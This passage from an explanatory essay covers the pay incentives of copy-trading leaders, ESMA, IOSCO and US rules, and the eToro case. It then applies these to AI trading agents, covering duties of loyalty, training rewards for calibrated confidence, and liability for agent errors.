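Fees based on the amount invested have a similar weakness. At eToro's rate of 1.5% a year, a successful bet would raise the fee on the copiers' $10,000 by $75 a year, and a failed one would cut it by $90. That alone would discourage the bet, but success can also attract new copiers, whose money raises the fee. If success attracted $2,000 of new money for a year and failure drove nobody away, the leader with a $100 stake would do as well by betting as by taking the sure gain. On TraderWagon, one or two average copiers brought that much. Even if failure drove everyone away, $6,000 of new money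 would be enough. Changing the fee therefore does little unless the platform also stops ranking leaders by short-term returns.

ZuluTrade pays leaders about $5 per $100,000 traded, so a leader would have to trade the copiers' $10,000 twenty times to earn $10. If each trade costs the copiers 0.02% of its value, they would pay $40. Guan suggests banning pay based on trading volume, and copiers would lose little from a ban.

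Copiers would probably do best if leaders earned a fee on the amount invested, held a stake that grew with that amount and were ranked on long-term results. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and a platform could test it by randomly assigning new leaders to different pay schemes.

### What a fair track record would include

Guan proposes that platforms calculate performance across all of a leader's portfolios and make leaders keep each portfolio open for a minimum time. Guan also proposes ending anonymity, at least across portfolios. Platforms could do this without publishing real names by verifying each leader's identity privately and showing all of that person's portfolios under one username. Leaders could still hide losses by using a friend's account or another platform.

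The combined record should be calculated from the money gained and lost instead of by averaging percentages. A leader who gains 100% on $100 and loses 50% on $10,000 has an average return of 25% but has lost $4,900.

The record should also include copiers' results, because they can be much worse than the leader's. In an earlier example, a leader doubled the money of 10 copiers, attracted 990 more and then lost 30%. If each copier invested $100, the leader's profile would show a 40% gain, while the copiers as a group would have lost $29,300 of their $100,000, or about 29%. The platform could show both figures side by side. The copiers' figure would have to exclude the leader's own accounts, since leaders could otherwise improve it by copying themselves.

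The record should include portfolios closed during the period it covers. A five-year return is inaccurate if it omits a portfolio closed in the second year. Guan also suggests publishing a summary of each leader's past losses.

Guan concedes that disclosure may not work, and the Heidelberg experiment supports that doubt. But corrected figures can protect people who never read them if the platform uses those figures to rank leaders.

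### Europe's rules on copy trading

*Supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023), a briefing from the EU's securities authority, ESMA, explains how existing investment law applies to copy trading. It interprets binding law but isn't binding itself. Automatic copying counts as portfolio management, so firms need authorization to offer it.

ESMA still considers a service portfolio management if trades go ahead unless the client cancels them within a time limit. Approving trades in bulk beforehand doesn't count as deciding on each one. The service would probably still be portfolio management even if clients could set loss limits or close positions themselves.

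The firm must then make sure the copied trades suit each client's finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. Leaders can't do this because they don't know who is copying them. ESMA expects firms to select leaders, limit what they can trade and stop unsuitable trades from being copied. If a leader switches from shares to leveraged currency bets, for example, the firm shouldn't automatically pass those bets on to a cautious client.

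The briefing is also relevant to leaderboards. Under the briefing, past performance shouldn't be the most prominent part of a firm's marketing, and it should cover five years, or at least one full year if the service is newer. Rankings based on 7 or 30 days, like those on Bybit and TraderWagon, cover far less time. On pay, ESMA tells supervisors to ask whether leaders earn more when they attract followers or when copiers trade more. It does not ban profit shares, so leaders can still have an incentive to gamble.

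Firms that manage portfolios must estimate costs before the service starts, based on the trades they expect, but they need not disclose the cost of each trade in advance. If a leader trades more than expected, the estimate could be far too low.

Only some of these expectations extend to cryptocurrency. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) applies the guidance on classifying copy trading to services under MiCA, the EU's cryptocurrency law, but not the briefing's sections on marketing, suitability and leaders' pay. For those, readers have to look to MiCA's own rules.

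### International guidance and the eToro case

IOSCO recommends five good practices for firms that offer copy trading:

- Check whether the service needs a license.
- Monitor marketing by the firm and its leaders, including what they disclose about pay.
- Set procedures for selecting and removing leaders.
- Review leaders' conduct and copiers' results.
- Assess conflicts of interest, including those that leaders' pay creates.

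These are guidance for regulators and firms, and they set no limits on leverage or profit shares. Some platforms go further by calculating a risk score for each leader and disabling copying when the score gets too high. But some regulators told IOSCO that firms didn't always oversee such controls effectively.

In Japan, leaders must register if they are paid for investment advice under a contract with the platform. Japan's regulator thinks this is probably why copy trading is uncommon there. The one company that offers it doesn't pay its leaders. The rule may have protected people from bad leaders, but IOSCO's report doesn't show whether investors ended up with better investments.

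Regulators also struggle to reach leaders and platforms abroad. IOSCO reports that many enforcement cases specifically involving copy trading were cross-border frauds by unlicensed businesses. Belgium's regulator finds it hard to act against foreign sellers of trading signals, because a signal that isn't presented as suitable for the individual often doesn't count as investment advice.

In August 2023, Australia's regulator, ASIC, sued eToro over contracts for difference (CFDs). It was ASIC's first lawsuit under rules that make firms define which customers a product is meant for. ASIC (2023) alleged that eToro had defined this group far too broadly, and it challenged the test eToro used to screen customers. Almost 20,000 customers lost money on CFDs between October 2021 and June 2023, according to CoinGeek's *Australian watchdog charges after eToro over high risk CFDs offering*. A spokesperson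 told Blockworks that eToro had since revised its definition (*Australian regulator sues eToro over crypto-related CFDs*).

The case has not yet produced a known ruling that could guide copy trading platforms. ASIC (2026) mentioned the lawsuit, but no judgment or settlement, when it announced nearly $40 million in refunds to CFD investors. Although IOSCO cites it as a copy trading case, the allegations concern which customers eToro let trade CFDs, so a win for ASIC might settle little about what leaders owe their copiers.

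ASIC can also act faster by issuing an interim stop order. It issued one against the broker FXCM in December 2025 over its definition of suitable CFD customers, and lifted it after FXCM changed the definition. Australia's special restrictions on CFDs expire in May 2027 unless ASIC renews them.

### Should American leaders count as investment advisers?

American investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests. Leaders on copy trading platforms generally avoid this duty because the money stays in the copiers' own accounts. Guan considers this a technicality, since the leader still makes the investment decisions.

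The copy-trading app dub has a registered advisory company that oversees "premium" portfolios and accepts a fiduciary duty toward the people who copy them. It accepts no such duty for portfolios that ordinary users create, although copying works the same way for both.

If leaders counted as advisers, most could no longer charge their copiers a profit share, because federal law generally limits performance fees to wealthy clients. The thresholds set in 2021 were $1.1 million under the adviser's management or a net worth of $2.2 million.

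A duty of loyalty would also help close a gap in fraud law. Without saying anything to copiers, a leader with many of them can buy a thinly traded stock, let their automatic purchases push up its price and then sell. Ordinary schemes of this kind need false claims to attract buyers, and fraud cases usually depend on proving those claims false.

Guan's other option is to regulate the platforms as brokers. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and Guan argues that a leader's trade, which the platform copies automatically, can count as a recommendation. Many platforms already have a registered broker, so this would require less new licensing than registering every leader.

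The strongest practical objection to treating leaders as advisers is the cost. Guan accepts that it could greatly shrink the business or even end it, and that some good leaders might leave along with the bad ones. Japan's experience makes this worry realistic. But American robo-advisers already operate under a fiduciary duty, so automated services can survive with one.

The proposal would also leave gaps. Some people copy the trades that politicians disclose, but those politicians have not agreed to advise anyone, and Guan doubts that the rules would apply to them. The law on advisers covers advice about securities, so it might not apply to copied traders who deal only in currencies or in cryptocurrencies that don't qualify as securities.

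Regulated advice can be poor too. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households that found advisers' own preferences explained more of the differences between clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or investment horizon did. The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable funds. But Guan cites a study by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi that found a fiduciary duty tends to improve the products brokers sell.

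Placing the main duty on the platform seems better, because a platform can ask copiers about their finances and see all of a leader's portfolios, whereas a leader knows little about the copiers. ESMA also makes the firm responsible, which lets ordinary traders share trades without each becoming a licensed adviser.

### Duties of loyalty for AI advisers

The European reasoning could apply to AI trading agents with little change. An agent that picks investments and trades without the customer's approval makes the same kind of decision as a portfolio manager. By ESMA's logic, giving the customer five minutes to object wouldn't change that. This is an inference, because ESMA's briefing doesn't discuss AI agents.

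American regulators have said that robo-advisers registered as investment advisers owe their clients the same duties as human advisers. It is less clear what a company that sells a general chat assistant owes a user who asks which fund to buy, because the company may never have agreed to act as an adviser.

A duty of loyalty must cover the whole design of a service to be effective. Feng and colleagues warn that even the software that signs up new clients may steer them toward premium services they don't need. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI. The rule would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts that put their interests ahead of investors', rather than just disclose them. Critics objected that it covered far too many ordinary tools. The commission withdrew the proposal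 in June 2025, which left the existing duties of brokers and advisers in place.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, resist the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice, so Article 14 would not ordinarily apply to a trading agent.

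These requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Even where the article applies, being able to override a system doesn't ensure better decisions. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### What pay reform means for AI

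An AI model has no money to put at risk, so pay reforms have to change how companies train models and earn money. The table gives a rough counterpart for each reform.

| Reform for leaders | Counterpart for AI advisers | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the losses | Training scores that penalize confident errors, and compensation from the company | A lower score doesn't repay the user |
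| High-water mark | Credit for a new version only if it beats the company's best earlier one | The company may choose an easy test |
| Delayed pay | User ratings collected after the outcome is known | Many users never find out, and market results are noisy |
| Clawback | Lower scores and refunded fees when advice proves wrong | Someone has to discover the error |
| Flat fee | A subscription without ads or commissions | Flattery may still keep subscribers |
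| Ban on volume fees | No payment per trade and no training reward for longer conversations | The company may still profit from frequent use |

Penalizing confident errors is the easiest of these to define precisely. One common method squares the gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its average penalty is:

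0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If the model states 100%, the average penalty rises to 0.30. It gets the best score by stating its true chance of being right. The method needs questions whose answers a grader can check, so it suits facts about fees and taxes better than a prediction about one stock.

### Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake?

In February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent everything it had, about $250,000 according to the bot. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) uses the case to introduce a review of the terms for AI agents at Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

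Finder reported in an August review that, under Robinhood's terms, customers accept all the risk of trades by agents they connect, and the company doesn't supervise or audit those agents. Robinhood released its own agents after the review, so the terms for those may differ. American investor insurance covers up to $500,000 of missing assets when a brokerage fails, but not losses from bad advice or a falling price.

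Liability should depend on what went wrong. If a customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock and it buys $10,000, the company that supplied the agent should pay, because it could have built in a limit. If the agent buys the right amount and the price falls, the customer should bear the loss. Robinhood says its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could settle many disputes.

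Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer tells an agent to find good trades and it chooses an unsuitable investment. In copy trading, when one firm automatically sends trades to another for execution, ESMA treats the sender as the portfolio manager and the other firm as the executor. By analogy, this suggests that the agent's supplier would have to ensure that the investment suits the customer, while a broker that only carries out the orders would have a narrower duty.

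Making companies repay every loss would encourage customers to take bad bets. A customer with $1,000 could tell an agent to take a bet with equal chances of gaining 50% or losing 60%. If the customer kept any gain and the company repaid any loss, then on average the customer would make $250 and the company would lose $300. Compensation should therefore cover losses caused by ignored instructions or breaches of duty, and customers should bear the ordinary risk of the investments they choose.
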